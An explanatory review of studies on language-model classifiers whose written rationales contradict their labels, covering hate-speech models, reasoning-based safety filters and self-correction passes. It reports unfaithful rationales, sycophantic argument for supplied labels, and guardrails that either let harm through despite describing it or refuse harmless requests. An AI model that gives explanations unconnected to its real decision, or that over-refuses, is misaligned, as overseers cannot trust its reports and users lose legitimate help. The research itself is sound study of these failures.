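# When a language model's explanation contradicts its classification, and whether self-reflection corrects it

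## Labels, written rationales and second passes

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and organisations use such models to sort text into categories. For example, a model might mark a social media post as hateful or acceptable, or a message to a health service as an emergency or routine. The model's final category is the label. Many systems also prompt the model to write a sentence or two of explanation, called the rationale. The label and rationale usually agree. They contradict each other when the rationale, read on its own, supports a different label, such as when it lists reasons why a post is hateful but the label is "acceptable".

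A common remedy is a second pass, in which another model call rechecks the item and its first label. Researchers call this self-reflection or self-correction when the same model does the rechecking. The second pass can correct a wrong label, but it can also introduce an error by changing a correct one.

### How a model produces a label and a reason

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Each token therefore depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written, but not on what it writes later.

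In Jurafsky and Martin's example of classification, the prompt is an unfinished statement about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", and the classifier compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. They add that prompts perform better when they list the allowed answers. A forced-choice prompt, which demands exactly one option from a fixed list, leaves no room for "unclear" or "a bit of both", however hedged the rationale.

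Once a system asks for a rationale as well, it has to ask for the two in some order. Write x for the item together with its instructions, y for the label and r for the rationale; p(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and the sign ~ means "drawn from". With the rationale first, the model generates

r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r).

With the label first, it generates

y ~ p(y | x), then r ~ p(r | x, y).

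*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes both designs, calling them explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. In predict-then-explain, the written rationale cannot have influenced the label, because the model had not yet written any of it when it produced the label. The rationale may still accurately describe what in the item mattered, but the model writes it with the label already in its context.

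When the rationale comes first, it can influence the label. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety classifier this way and writes the probability of the whole output as p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r), where x is the input, r the rationale and y the label. Its "reflection" is a rationale placed before the verdict in a single output, not a second pass. Asking for the label first changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities. If the joint probability stayed the same, the order would not affect how often each label comes out, because p(r, y | x) also equals p(y | x) p(r | x, y). *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared the two orders in models that are now old. GPT-4's label accuracy differed significantly on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first, while Gemini 1.5 showed no significant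 difference. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tests the effect of order by changing it and holding everything else fixed.

Recent reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before the visible reply. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) accordingly splits each output into a reasoning trace, an optional explanation and a final answer. A reply that puts its label before its explanation can still have a trace before both.

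### Why a rationale written first does not bind the label

The label y comes from p(y | x, r), so it depends on the input x as well as the rationale r. If it came from the rationale alone, p(y | r), it would follow whatever the rationale supports, unless the rationale was misread. *e-SNLI* (2018), which introduced a dataset of human-written explanations for judgements about pairs of sentences, included a design of this kind, in which one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation only. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves the name explain-then-predict for such designs and puts step-by-step reasoning by a language model in a different class, because there the answer depends on both the input and the explanation.

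The label is a new prediction, and several things besides the rationale can affect it. The item's wording may favour a label that the rationale contradicts, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) finds signs that some answers form before the reasoning does. The label's name also matters. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) studied small models that return a probability for each of several options, each with a short name and a written definition. On ordinary classification tasks, deleting all the definitions barely changed one model's accuracy (0.849 with them, 0.856 without). The researchers then gave each class another class's name but kept its correct definition. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the model had relied on the definitions, but it fell to 0.136, so the decisions were following the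 names. The same swap reduced the accuracy of three ordinary language models, used as classifiers on the same tasks, by between 0.30 and 0.55.

The effect occurred in the small models because the software wrote the option's name into the model's input in front of the definition. When the researchers removed the name and changed nothing else, the effect disappeared. These systems write no rationales, but the result suggests one way a contradiction could arise in systems that do, with the rationale applying the developer's written rule while the label follows the everyday meaning of its name.

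The answer format also affects how consistently a model classifies. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) reports that natural-language labels raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points over the baseline format, while the rate at which answers flipped when the labels were reordered rose by 59.5 points. A rationale about an item's content would be unlikely to mention the order of the options.

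### Precision, recall and F1

Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, says little when one category is rare. Take an invented batch of 100 posts, of which 10 are hateful. A model flags 12 posts, and 8 of those are hateful. It has missed 2 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, here 8/12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of deserving items that the model flags, here 8/10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure, and *Text Classification* (2026), a set of course notes, gives the usual formula:

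F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

Accuracy in this batch is 94%. A model that never flagged anything would reach 90% and catch no hateful post at all.

### Contradiction, error and unfaithfulness

A reader can detect a contradiction from the output alone, by comparing the rationale with the label. An error is a label that differs from the correct one, so finding it requires an outside standard, such as an expert's judgement. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale describes what actually produced the label, and a reader can't determine this from the output.

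Contradiction, error and unfaithfulness need not occur together. In an invented example, the manager of a block of flats uses a model to sort tenants' messages into "urgent" and "can wait", and the model labels anything typed in capitals as urgent. A tenant writes in capitals about a smell of gas. The model labels the message "urgent" and cites the gas in its rationale. The label is correct and the rationale agrees with it, but the rationale is unfaithful because the model based the label on the capitals.

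Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and convincing an explanation looks to people. In a common test of faithfulness that Sun describes, researchers insert a word into the input, and if the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Critics say the test measures only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because it does not examine whether the same internal computation produced both the explanation and the prediction. Every faithfulness figure relies on some proxy, since nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly and check the tests against it.

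The proxy in *RFEval* has two parts. An output passes the consistency test if its reasoning, explanation and answer all take the same stance, or if the text explicitly identifies and justifies any change. It passes the causal influence test if planting flawed reasoning in the model's trace changes the stance of its later reasoning or its answer. *RFEval* measures accuracy separately. Across twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of the evaluated cases failed at least one test. Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers had planted the flawed reasoning, and inconsistency in undisturbed outputs was comparatively rare, so this figure is not a contradiction rate. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the proxy score was 0.09 and not significant. Some outputs followed flawed reasoning coherently to a wrong answer,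 while others dropped it without saying so and answered correctly.

A contradiction gives some evidence about whether a rationale is faithful. If the rationale argues for one label and the model outputs another, something the rationale leaves out must have influenced the label. Agreement between the two doesn't show that the rationale includes everything that influenced the label.

### Right and wrong rationales beside right and wrong labels

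Suppose a tenant in the same invented building reports water dripping through a ceiling light. The correct label is "urgent", because water has reached the wiring. A rationale counts as right here if, read on its own, it supports the correct label. Suppose also that a second pass only reads the rationale and makes the label match it.

| Rationale | First label | Contradiction? | Label after the second pass |
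|---|---|---|---|
| Right: water near wiring is dangerous | Right: urgent | No | Urgent, still right |
| Right: water near wiring is dangerous | Wrong: can wait | Yes | Urgent, repaired |
| Wrong: a slow drip only leaves a stain | Right: urgent | Yes | Can wait, spoiled |
| Wrong: a slow drip only leaves a stain | Wrong: can wait | No | Can wait, still wrong |

A second pass that changes the label to match the rationale helps on balance only if the rationale is right more often than the label when the two contradict each other. Counting contradictions does not show which is right more often. The pass also cannot correct a wrong label if the rationale supports it. With more than two categories, the label and rationale can contradict each other and both be wrong, so aligning them replaces one error with another. A rationale can also support the correct label for an irrelevant reason, such as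 the tenant sounding angry, and the table would still count it as right.

Two rates describe the outcome of any second pass. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong first labels that it makes right. The overturn rate, o, is the share of right first labels that it makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracks the same quantities under other names and shows how they combine with a, the accuracy of the first answers:

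change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × o.

Two of Zhang's results show how much a matters. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and overturned 19.1% of its right ones. On yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% and overturned only 5.4%. Yet the small model gained 25.5 points and the large one lost 1.1. The small model had started at 17.4% accuracy and had few right answers to lose; the large one had started at about 89%. (A start of 17.4% is oddly low for that model on school arithmetic, and Zhang warns that the way a script extracts answers can change such counts, so the size of the gain deserves some suspicion. The arithmetic holds regardless.)

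### Kinds of second pass

The simplest second pass asks the model to reconsider in the same conversation. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues followed each answer to a yes/no question with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell in all seven models they tried, which are now old. Llama-3.1-8B changed 58.8% of its right answers to wrong ones, and o1-preview changed 13.2%.

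A fresh call starts without the earlier conversation, so it may correct more errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Direct comparisons are less clear. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script and had one model look for them. Review in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same session. A single same-session review reached 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh-session result. The task was also to find defects in documents, which is quite different from checking one label.

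Depending on the design, the second call may receive the item alone, the item with its first label, or the item with both the label and the rationale. A call that receives neither label nor rationale is a separate classification and cannot detect a contradiction. A call that receives the rationale can detect one, but it may also adopt a mistake from the rationale. In another experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) showed reviewing models only the finished piece, without the original request. F1 rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker reviewing models and did not rise for the strongest, though Song did not test these differences for significance. Showing a model its own answer again may add very little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that the repeated answer contains nothing that conflicts with what the model had before, and finds that the "revision"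 behaves like generating a new answer.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has only its own output to go on, from revision guided by retrieved documents, software tools, people or other models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports steadier gains when the model can consult outside resources on the second pass. Some experiments provide outside information by accident. If researchers ask for a revision only when the first answer was wrong, the model can infer from the request that it made a mistake, and no correct answer can be changed to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by asking for a revision of every answer.

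A different model can do the second pass, but this is no longer self-reflection. Song found that one fresh review by the original model and one by another model together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models.

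Finally, a system needs an instruction for the second call and a rule for accepting its result. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same yes/no answers. Average accuracy fell under all five, least under the neutral wording, and pressing the models harder to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. In some other runs, Zhang instructed the model to return "keep" or "change" on the second call. In one of these, OLMo-3-7B had 533 of 1,319 arithmetic answers right before the second pass and the same 533 afterwards. The model explicitly returned "keep" 869 times, and the software defaulted to "keep" in another 432 cases.

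## Hate-speech classifiers whose explanation and label disagree

Contradictions are easy to spot in content moderation, because each category has a written definition and the rationales often repeat its wording. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) give an example in *SMARTER* from a language model they trained to sort social media posts into "Hate", "Offensive" and "Normal". According to the rationale, the post uses a word for gay people as an insult, the language demeans them for their sexual orientation, and this meets the definition of hate speech. But the rationale ends with the conclusion that the post is therefore "Normal", which is also the label.

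The rationale contradicts itself. Its last sentence had already put the word "Normal" in the context when the model produced the label, so the label follows that sentence and conflicts with the argument before it. Nghiem and colleagues print neither the post nor its correct label, so a reader can't tell whether the argument or the label was right. The model may well have let a hateful post through, but if the post used the slur as some gay people use it of themselves, the label was right and the argument was wrong. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, note that the people who labelled this dataset could disagree about reclaimed slurs.

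### The models and the labelling tasks

*SMARTER* is a method for training a small model to label posts and explain the labels when few human-labelled examples are available. Nghiem and colleagues applied it to COT-T5-XL (T5), which has 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Llama), which has 8 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and both models have far fewer of them than the models behind commercial chatbots.

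The first of the three tasks, HateXplain, contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, and uses the three labels in the example above. The second, Latent Hate, contains 19,112 tweets, which the model must mark as not hateful, explicitly hateful or implicitly hateful (coded or indirect). In the third, Implicit Hate, the model must sort 4,153 of the implicitly hateful tweets into six kinds, such as irony, threats and stereotypes.

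In every task, the prompt contains the definitions and the post, and the model must write an explanation before giving exactly one label.

### Measuring contradiction by textual entailment

One text entails another if a person who accepts the first should also accept the second. Nghiem and colleagues used this idea to count contradictions. They gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, each label and its rationale, without the post or the correct label, and asked whether the rationale supported the label, contradicted it or did neither. (A fourth answer covered outputs with a missing part.)

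The researchers tested each model after training it on its own explanations, and again after further training on the other model's explanations. The table shows the share of outputs in which the explanation contradicted the label.

| Task | T5, own explanations | T5, then Llama's | Llama, own explanations | Llama, then T5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Latent Hate | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
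| Implicit Hate | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The HateXplain test set has about 1,200 posts, so the highest rate in the table is about 43 contradictory outputs. The rate rose in all six comparisons after training on the other model's explanations. Nghiem and colleagues describe the rise as 2–3%, but in their table it ranges from 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

One author independently assessed 150 randomly chosen outputs to check the judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92. This is high, but at the contradiction rates above, a random sample of 150 would contain only about three contradictions, so the check is weak evidence of how many the judge misses.

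The rates are probably low partly because of the form of the rationales. In the printed examples, the rationale usually paraphrases the definition of the chosen label, and many end by naming it, so the rationale almost automatically supports the label, even when the label is wrong. For example, two of the trained models labelled a post "Offensive", explaining that its language was rude, hurtful and insulting, when the correct label was "Hate". After the extra training, both labelled it "Hate", explaining that it attacked a group for its sexual orientation.

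Nghiem and colleagues then applied a stricter test to the rationales that had passed, asking GPT-4o-mini to compare them with the official definition of the label. Between 0.9% and 3.6% of these rationales conflicted with the definition. After Llama was trained on T5's explanations, about 6% of all its outputs on Implicit Hate failed one test or the other.

The contradictions also differed between the two models. Llama's rationales often described something offensive and then gave the label "Normal". T5's tended to begin with a label and end by rejecting it. One T5 rationale opens with "Not Hate", identifies nothing hateful in the post, and ends by stating that the post does not meet the criteria for "Not Hate". Only the last sentence is wrong, perhaps because of a muddled double negative, so a second pass that relied on it would make the output worse. On Implicit Hate, both models tended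 to justify one label with the definition of another. One rationale describes sarcasm about a border wall, which fits "irony", but the label is "threatening".

A single mismatch rate does not show which way the explanation and label disagree. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, apply the same kind of test to models that decide whether a program meets its requirements. Their judge, GPT-4o, separates rejections whose rationale defends the code from approvals whose rationale finds fault with it. The same split would be useful in moderation, because leaving up a post that the explanation describes as hateful has different consequences from removing one it describes as harmless.

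### Training on explanations for wrong labels

The training method may produce some contradictions. Nghiem and colleagues first trained each model on a small number of posts with correct labels and explanations. They then gave the model each post with every possible label in turn, correct or incorrect, along with the label's definition, and asked it to explain why that label applied. A model given a harmless post and the label "Hate" thus had to argue that the post was hateful.

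The models could argue for whichever label the prompt supplied, so a fluent rationale is weak evidence for a label. Nghiem and colleagues call this habit sycophantic and deliberately exploited it. However, the models did not always keep the supplied label. When the researchers later asked both models to explain the correct labels of 384 posts, the label in the output matched the supplied one for 342 and differed for the other 42.

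The explanations for wrong labels served as bad examples in a technique called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. With three possible labels, 100 posts yield 200 pairs. Write r⁺ and y⁺ for the rationale and label in the preferred text, and r⁻ and y⁻ for those in the rejected text. DPO pushes the model to increase

log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − log p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)

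compared with the same difference before this stage of training.

Because the rationale comes before the label, the probability of the rejected text is p(r⁻ | x) × p(y⁻ | x, r⁻). Training can lower this product by making the rationale for the wrong label less likely, or by making the wrong label less likely to follow that rationale. A model changed only in the second way might wrongly argue that a harmless post is "Hate" and then correctly label it "Normal".

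Nghiem and colleagues did not test this mechanism, which is inferred from the mathematics. In the intended training pairs, the rationale and label agree in both the preferred and the rejected text, so no pair directly trains the model to avoid a mismatch. The researchers report no contradiction rates for the models before DPO, so their results don't show whether DPO raised the rate, lowered it or had no effect. They also offer no firm explanation for the increase after training on the other model's explanations.

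### Whether the contradictory outputs had wrong labels

Nghiem and colleagues do not report how many of the contradictory outputs had wrong labels, but their other results show that more contradictions do not always mean more errors. After training on Llama's explanations, T5 contradicted itself more often on all three tasks, yet its labels improved. Compared with a version trained on the same number of posts using only its own explanations, its F1, averaged over the labels, rose from 0.62 to 0.66 on HateXplain, from 0.65 to 0.66 on Latent Hate and from 0.59 to 0.61 on Implicit Hate. Llama's contradictions also increased, but unlike T5's, its F1 stayed below that of its single-model version.

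Most wrong labels must have come with a rationale that did not contradict them. Llama's best F1 on HateXplain, 0.64, implies that roughly a third of the labels were wrong, but only 1% to 4% of outputs on that task contained a contradiction. Repairing contradictions could therefore remove only a small share of the errors. Jin and Chen found the same kind of error in code review, where models gave bad reasons that still supported their wrong rejections. They sorted 4,190 rationales that models had written when rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48.2% attributed the rejection to faulty logic, often without a counterexample that anyone could check, and 14.1% added a requirement that the task did not contain.

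Hu and Lee provide the closest evidence on whether weak explanations accompany wrong labels. They score a hate-speech explanation from 0 to 1 by averaging four checks: whether it states a conclusion, whether the words it quotes affect the model's prediction, whether it names a protected group, and whether these elements fit the label. Three annotators with moderation experience assessed 600 explanations by GPT-4o. When the model's label differed from the dataset's, the annotators preferred the model's label in 74.8% of cases if the explanation scored above 0.5, and in 22.7% if it scored 0.5 or lower.

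This suggests that explanation quality carries some information about the label. But the result does not isolate contradictions, because three of the four checks measure something else. The annotators also read the explanations before giving their own view, so a good explanation may have persuaded them. Some of the dataset's labels are also doubtful. Hu and Lee show a post that openly expresses hatred of a racial group but is labeled "non-hateful".

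### Why other studies report different rates

The measured rate of contradiction depends heavily on how a contradiction is defined. On HateXplain, 13% of GPT-4o's outputs fail Hu and Lee's consistency check, as do 21% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's and 68% of Mistral-7B's. A "hateful" label passes only if the rationale names a protected group and quotes words whose removal changes the predicted probability of hate by at least 0.3. A "non-hateful" label fails whenever the rationale names a protected group, even to explain that the post doesn't attack that group. Many of these failures would therefore not count as contradictions in *SMARTER*. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the printed formula for non-hateful labels also appears to reward a large change in probability, while the accompanying text describes the opposite aim. Mistral-7B's labels were slightly more accurate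 than the Llama model's (67.0% against 63.5%), despite its much lower consistency.

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) also used a broad definition in an early attempt to measure the problem, *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*. They tested models on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations. In one example, a guard is a big fan of a writer because "he" was the best at writing romantic novels. The model correctly reasoned that the guard admired the writer's novels, but answered that "he" meant the guard. On 50 such sentences, between 28% and 38% of GPT-3.5's outputs were self-contradictory, depending on the prompt.

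That count includes correct answers with faulty reasoning, even when the reasoning supports the answer. In a larger set of 353 sentences that run against occupational stereotypes, Liu and colleagues counted 129 self-contradictory outputs from GPT-3.5, or 37%. Their breakdown implies that about 33 of these, or 9% of all the sentences, had either sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer or reasoning that contradicted itself. On sentences that match the stereotypes, the overall rate was 56% and the narrower rate about 3%. The narrower count still differs slightly from the one in *SMARTER*, because it includes reasoning that left out evidence or stopped before reaching an answer, but using it removes most of the apparent gap between the two studies.

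The same definition explains an odd result for Claude 3 Opus. Its self-contradiction rate on WinoBias was 10% when it answered first, 64% when it reasoned first without worked examples, and 8% when it reasoned first with worked examples in the prompt. In the 64% condition its accuracy was 90%, so at least 27 of the 32 outputs the researchers counted as self-contradictory had the correct answer. These are old models and each condition had only 50 sentences, but the results show how strongly a prompt can affect a single model's rate.

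Disagreement between explanation and label also depends on the task. A WinoBias sentence mentions two people of the same grammatical kind, and Liu and colleagues observed that a model may reason about the first person and choose them before connecting the argument to the second. In *SMARTER*, by contrast, the prompt includes definitions that the model can repeat before giving its label.

Human and model judges may also count contradictions differently. Two members of Liu's team annotated the WinoBias outputs by hand. When the team asked GPT-4 to find the same contradictions in GPT-3.5's outputs, it scored an F1 of 0.25 with a simple yes/no question and 0.52 with detailed definitions of the possible faults, while student volunteers averaged 0.67. GPT-4o-mini's task in *SMARTER* was easier, because it only had to compare a rationale with one label, without assessing the quality of the reasoning.

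*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 wrong answers from LLaMA-2-7B models trained to write a rationale first, all on questions that versions trained without rationales had answered correctly. The reasoning was wrong in 75 cases and merely restated the question in 23, and the answer conflicted with the reasoning in only 2. Because this 2% is a share of selected errors rather than of all outputs, it doesn't confirm the similar-looking rates in *SMARTER*. The models also answered each question ten times and kept the most common answer, which may have hidden occasional mismatches between reasoning and answer. The result does support the point that wrong labels usually come with rationales that don't make the error apparent.

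In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether a text was toxic and why, then showed each model its reasons and asked whether it needed any more to justify its decision. Llama-3.3-70B treated its reasons as sufficient for more than 90% of the texts. Llama-3.1-8B did so for about 40% to 60%, but supplied additional reasons at least 80% of the time anyway. Ministral-8B treated its reasons as sufficient only three times across five datasets, and its replies often did not address the question.

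These results show that smaller models answer questions about their own explanations unreliably. They don't measure how often explanations contradict labels, because a model can output a request for more reasons without giving any reason against its label. Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether models would confirm that each reason alone was enough to make a text toxic. Even the 70-billion-parameter model usually did not, but the test assumes that one valid reason is always enough, which a human moderator might dispute for mild cases.

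### Right labels with wrong reasons

An entailment test cannot detect a rationale that supports the correct label with false or irrelevant reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found such cases among hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on the picture and caption together. They asked four older models that accept images to label 500 memes, half of them hateful, and then briefly justify each label.

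GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but its justification cited a neutral part of the caption as the problem and left out the phrase about a shooting range that made the meme hateful. LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme as hateful, but its justification cited a phrase that was not in the image. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report how often the models gave wrong justifications for correct labels.

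In another of their cases, the rationale changed with the label and agreed with it both times. Without worked examples in the prompt, LLaVA-7B labelled a joke about the Holocaust hateful and pointed to the Nazi soldiers in the photograph. With three worked examples about other memes, it labelled the same joke non-hateful and described the photograph as an old black-and-white picture of people doing nothing hateful.

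Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from the flawed justifications that the models reached their labels through shortcuts. The evidence does not establish this, because the prompt asked for the label first. The phrase about the shooting range may have led GPT-4o mini to its label even though the model left the phrase out of the justification it wrote afterwards.

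## Safety filters that describe a harm and then answer "safe"

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a separate model that checks what users send to a chatbot, what the chatbot replies, or both. The surrounding software can then block anything the filter labels harmful. The label often takes effect before anyone has read the filter's rationale, so a contradiction between them can cause harm immediately. For example, a user might ask how to secretly read a partner's messages. If the rationale describes this as an invasion of the partner's privacy but the label is "unharmful", the chatbot could still answer.

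### Why some filters write reasoning first

Many filters output only a label. Developers train them on thousands of examples that people have sorted under a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a filter is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. It is fast and inexpensive to run, but developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the developer's policy and each message as input, write their reasoning and then give a decision. Developers can revise the policy without retraining the model and read its reasoning to see how it applied the policy.

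However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the same models warns that their reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI also found that filters trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still classify more accurately than these reasoning models. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI's own products use small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews.

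Researchers have also trained filters to reason about a fixed set of harms. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a filter of the same name on about 127,000 examples with 460,000 written reasoning steps. It has become a standard comparison for researchers who want to make such reasoning more consistent and for those who want to remove it.

### Under-enforcement and over-enforcement

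*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a filter's label can contradict its rationale. In under-enforcement, the rationale identifies a harm but the label is "unharmful", so harmful content may get through. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports a harmless reading but the label is "harmful", so a user may be refused without good reason.

A rationale can also support its label and still misapply the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore score each output on both counts:

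S = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment.

Policy grounding measures how correctly the rationale applies the policy to the message, and decision entailment measures how well the label follows from the rationale. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. The policy in the experiments covers 25 categories of risk, from drug crimes to bad medical advice.

Another language model supplies both scores. It is instructed to rate decision entailment with a whole number from 1 to 10, where 10 means that the rationale fully supports the label and 1 to 3 means a severe contradiction. It is also instructed to deduct two points for every type of harm that the rationale misses, so a rationale can score low because it is incomplete, even if it contradicts nothing.

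Averages of these scores are hard to interpret because the same average can occur with or without contradictions. If 92 of 100 outputs score 10 for entailment and the other 8 contradict themselves and score 2, the average is 9.36. It is also 9.36 if 36 outputs score 10, 64 score 9, and none contains a contradiction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and recommend reading its scores alongside F1.

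### Filtering the training rationales

Most moderation datasets contain labels but no rationales, so Wang and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write them. They gave it the policy, a message and the correct label, and it explained why the label applied. They scored each rationale with the formula above and discarded those that scored below a threshold. They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters to write the remaining rationales, each followed by the correct label.

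Both parts of the score helped select useful examples. With both, the finished 7-billion-parameter filter reached an average F1 of 81.58 out of 100 on user prompts. Without the entailment check it reached 80.88, and without the grounding check 79.90. The grounding check, which tests whether the rationales apply the policy correctly, seems to have mattered more than the entailment check, which tests whether the labels follow from the rationales. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 already had the correct label, and its rationales seldom contradicted it.

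### Separate components for the rationale and the label

Wang and colleagues suspected that a model could learn to write good rationales and still choose its labels through a partly separate internal process, so they examined attention heads. A language model has many of these small components. As the model processes a token, each head selects some earlier tokens and passes information from them into the current calculation.

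The researchers used causal tracing, which finds the components that affect a particular output, to identify the heads most involved in writing the rationale and those most involved in setting the label. The two sets were partly distinct and varied between models. This suggests that a contradiction might arise when the heads that set the label use the message in ways the rationale does not mention.

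The second training step tries to keep the two sets working together. For each set, the researchers add up the heads' average outputs to get a function vector, a list of numbers that summarises what those heads contribute to the task. Call the vector for the rationale v_R and the one for the label v_Y. The researchers also compute reference vectors, v_R* and v_Y*, from examples with high consistency scores. Training then penalises the model by

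‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η ‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and η is a weight. The first two terms keep each vector close to its reference. The third is zero if both vectors move away from their references by the same amount in the same direction, and grows as their movements diverge. A separate penalty stops the model's outputs from changing too much overall.

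Aligning the heads found by causal tracing worked best, followed by aligning the model's last layer. Aligning randomly chosen heads gave only a limited improvement, so the choice of heads appears to matter. But matching average activity does not prove that the label now depends on the rationale. A more direct test would be to change the rationale and check whether the label changes too, much as *RFEval* did by planting flawed reasoning.

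### The size of the gains

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter filter and several variants. The consistency scores are for user prompts. Where two figures appear, Wang and colleagues give different scores for the same model in different tables.

| Filter | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | Consistency (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 or 8.39 |
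| ConsisGuard without the filtered rationales | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 |
| ConsisGuard without the internal alignment | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 |
| DPO in place of the internal alignment | 80.69 | 80.88 | 9.65 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.36 or 9.39 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82 | 81.22 | not given |

Most of the improvement over the base model comes from training on the filtered rationales. The internal alignment adds 0.48 points on prompts and 0.87 on replies. ConsisGuard leads GuardReasoner-8B by 0.76 points on prompts and 0.43 on replies.

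Gaps this small could partly reflect chance differences between training runs, and the published tables don't report the spread across runs. The lead over GuardReasoner also depends on the base model. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 80.59 on prompts and 80.86 on replies, slightly below GuardReasoner-8B on both. Both kinds of enforcement failure became less common after filtering, and even less common after the internal alignment, but the model judge's scores also define those failures.

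### More consistent, but less accurate

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the internal alignment with DPO, the preference training used in *SMARTER*. This filter was more consistent than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but less accurate (an F1 of 80.69 against 81.58), and the same was true on replies. A filter can become more consistent by writing rationales that fit its labels, even when those labels are wrong.

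This one comparison is fairly weak evidence. The base model's F1 is identical in two of the published tables, but its consistency score differs between them by 0.37, which is more than the 0.29 separating DPO from ConsisGuard. Two other rows are better evidence. The filter scored 9.13 for consistency without the filtered rationales and 9.11 without the internal alignment, yet its F1 was 5.2 points higher without the internal alignment. Among the 3-billion-parameter versions, the one without the filtered rationales was more consistent than the one without the internal alignment (8.53 against 8.20), but its F1 was 6.5 points lower.

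Consistency may still help identify doubtful outputs from a single filter. When Wang and colleagues grouped outputs by consistency score, the groups with lower scores also had lower F1. But part of this link comes from how consistency is scored. The judge checks whether the rationale applies the policy correctly, and a rationale that misreads the policy will often accompany a wrong label.

### Removing the written reasoning

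Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether the reasoning improves accuracy. Na trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on GuardReasoner's examples, one to write the reasoning and then the label and the other to write only the label, and kept everything else the same. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with the reasoning and 81.42 without it. On T5-base, a smaller model of a different design, the reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats this result as supporting evidence only, because that design may have particular trouble generating a verdict after a long text.

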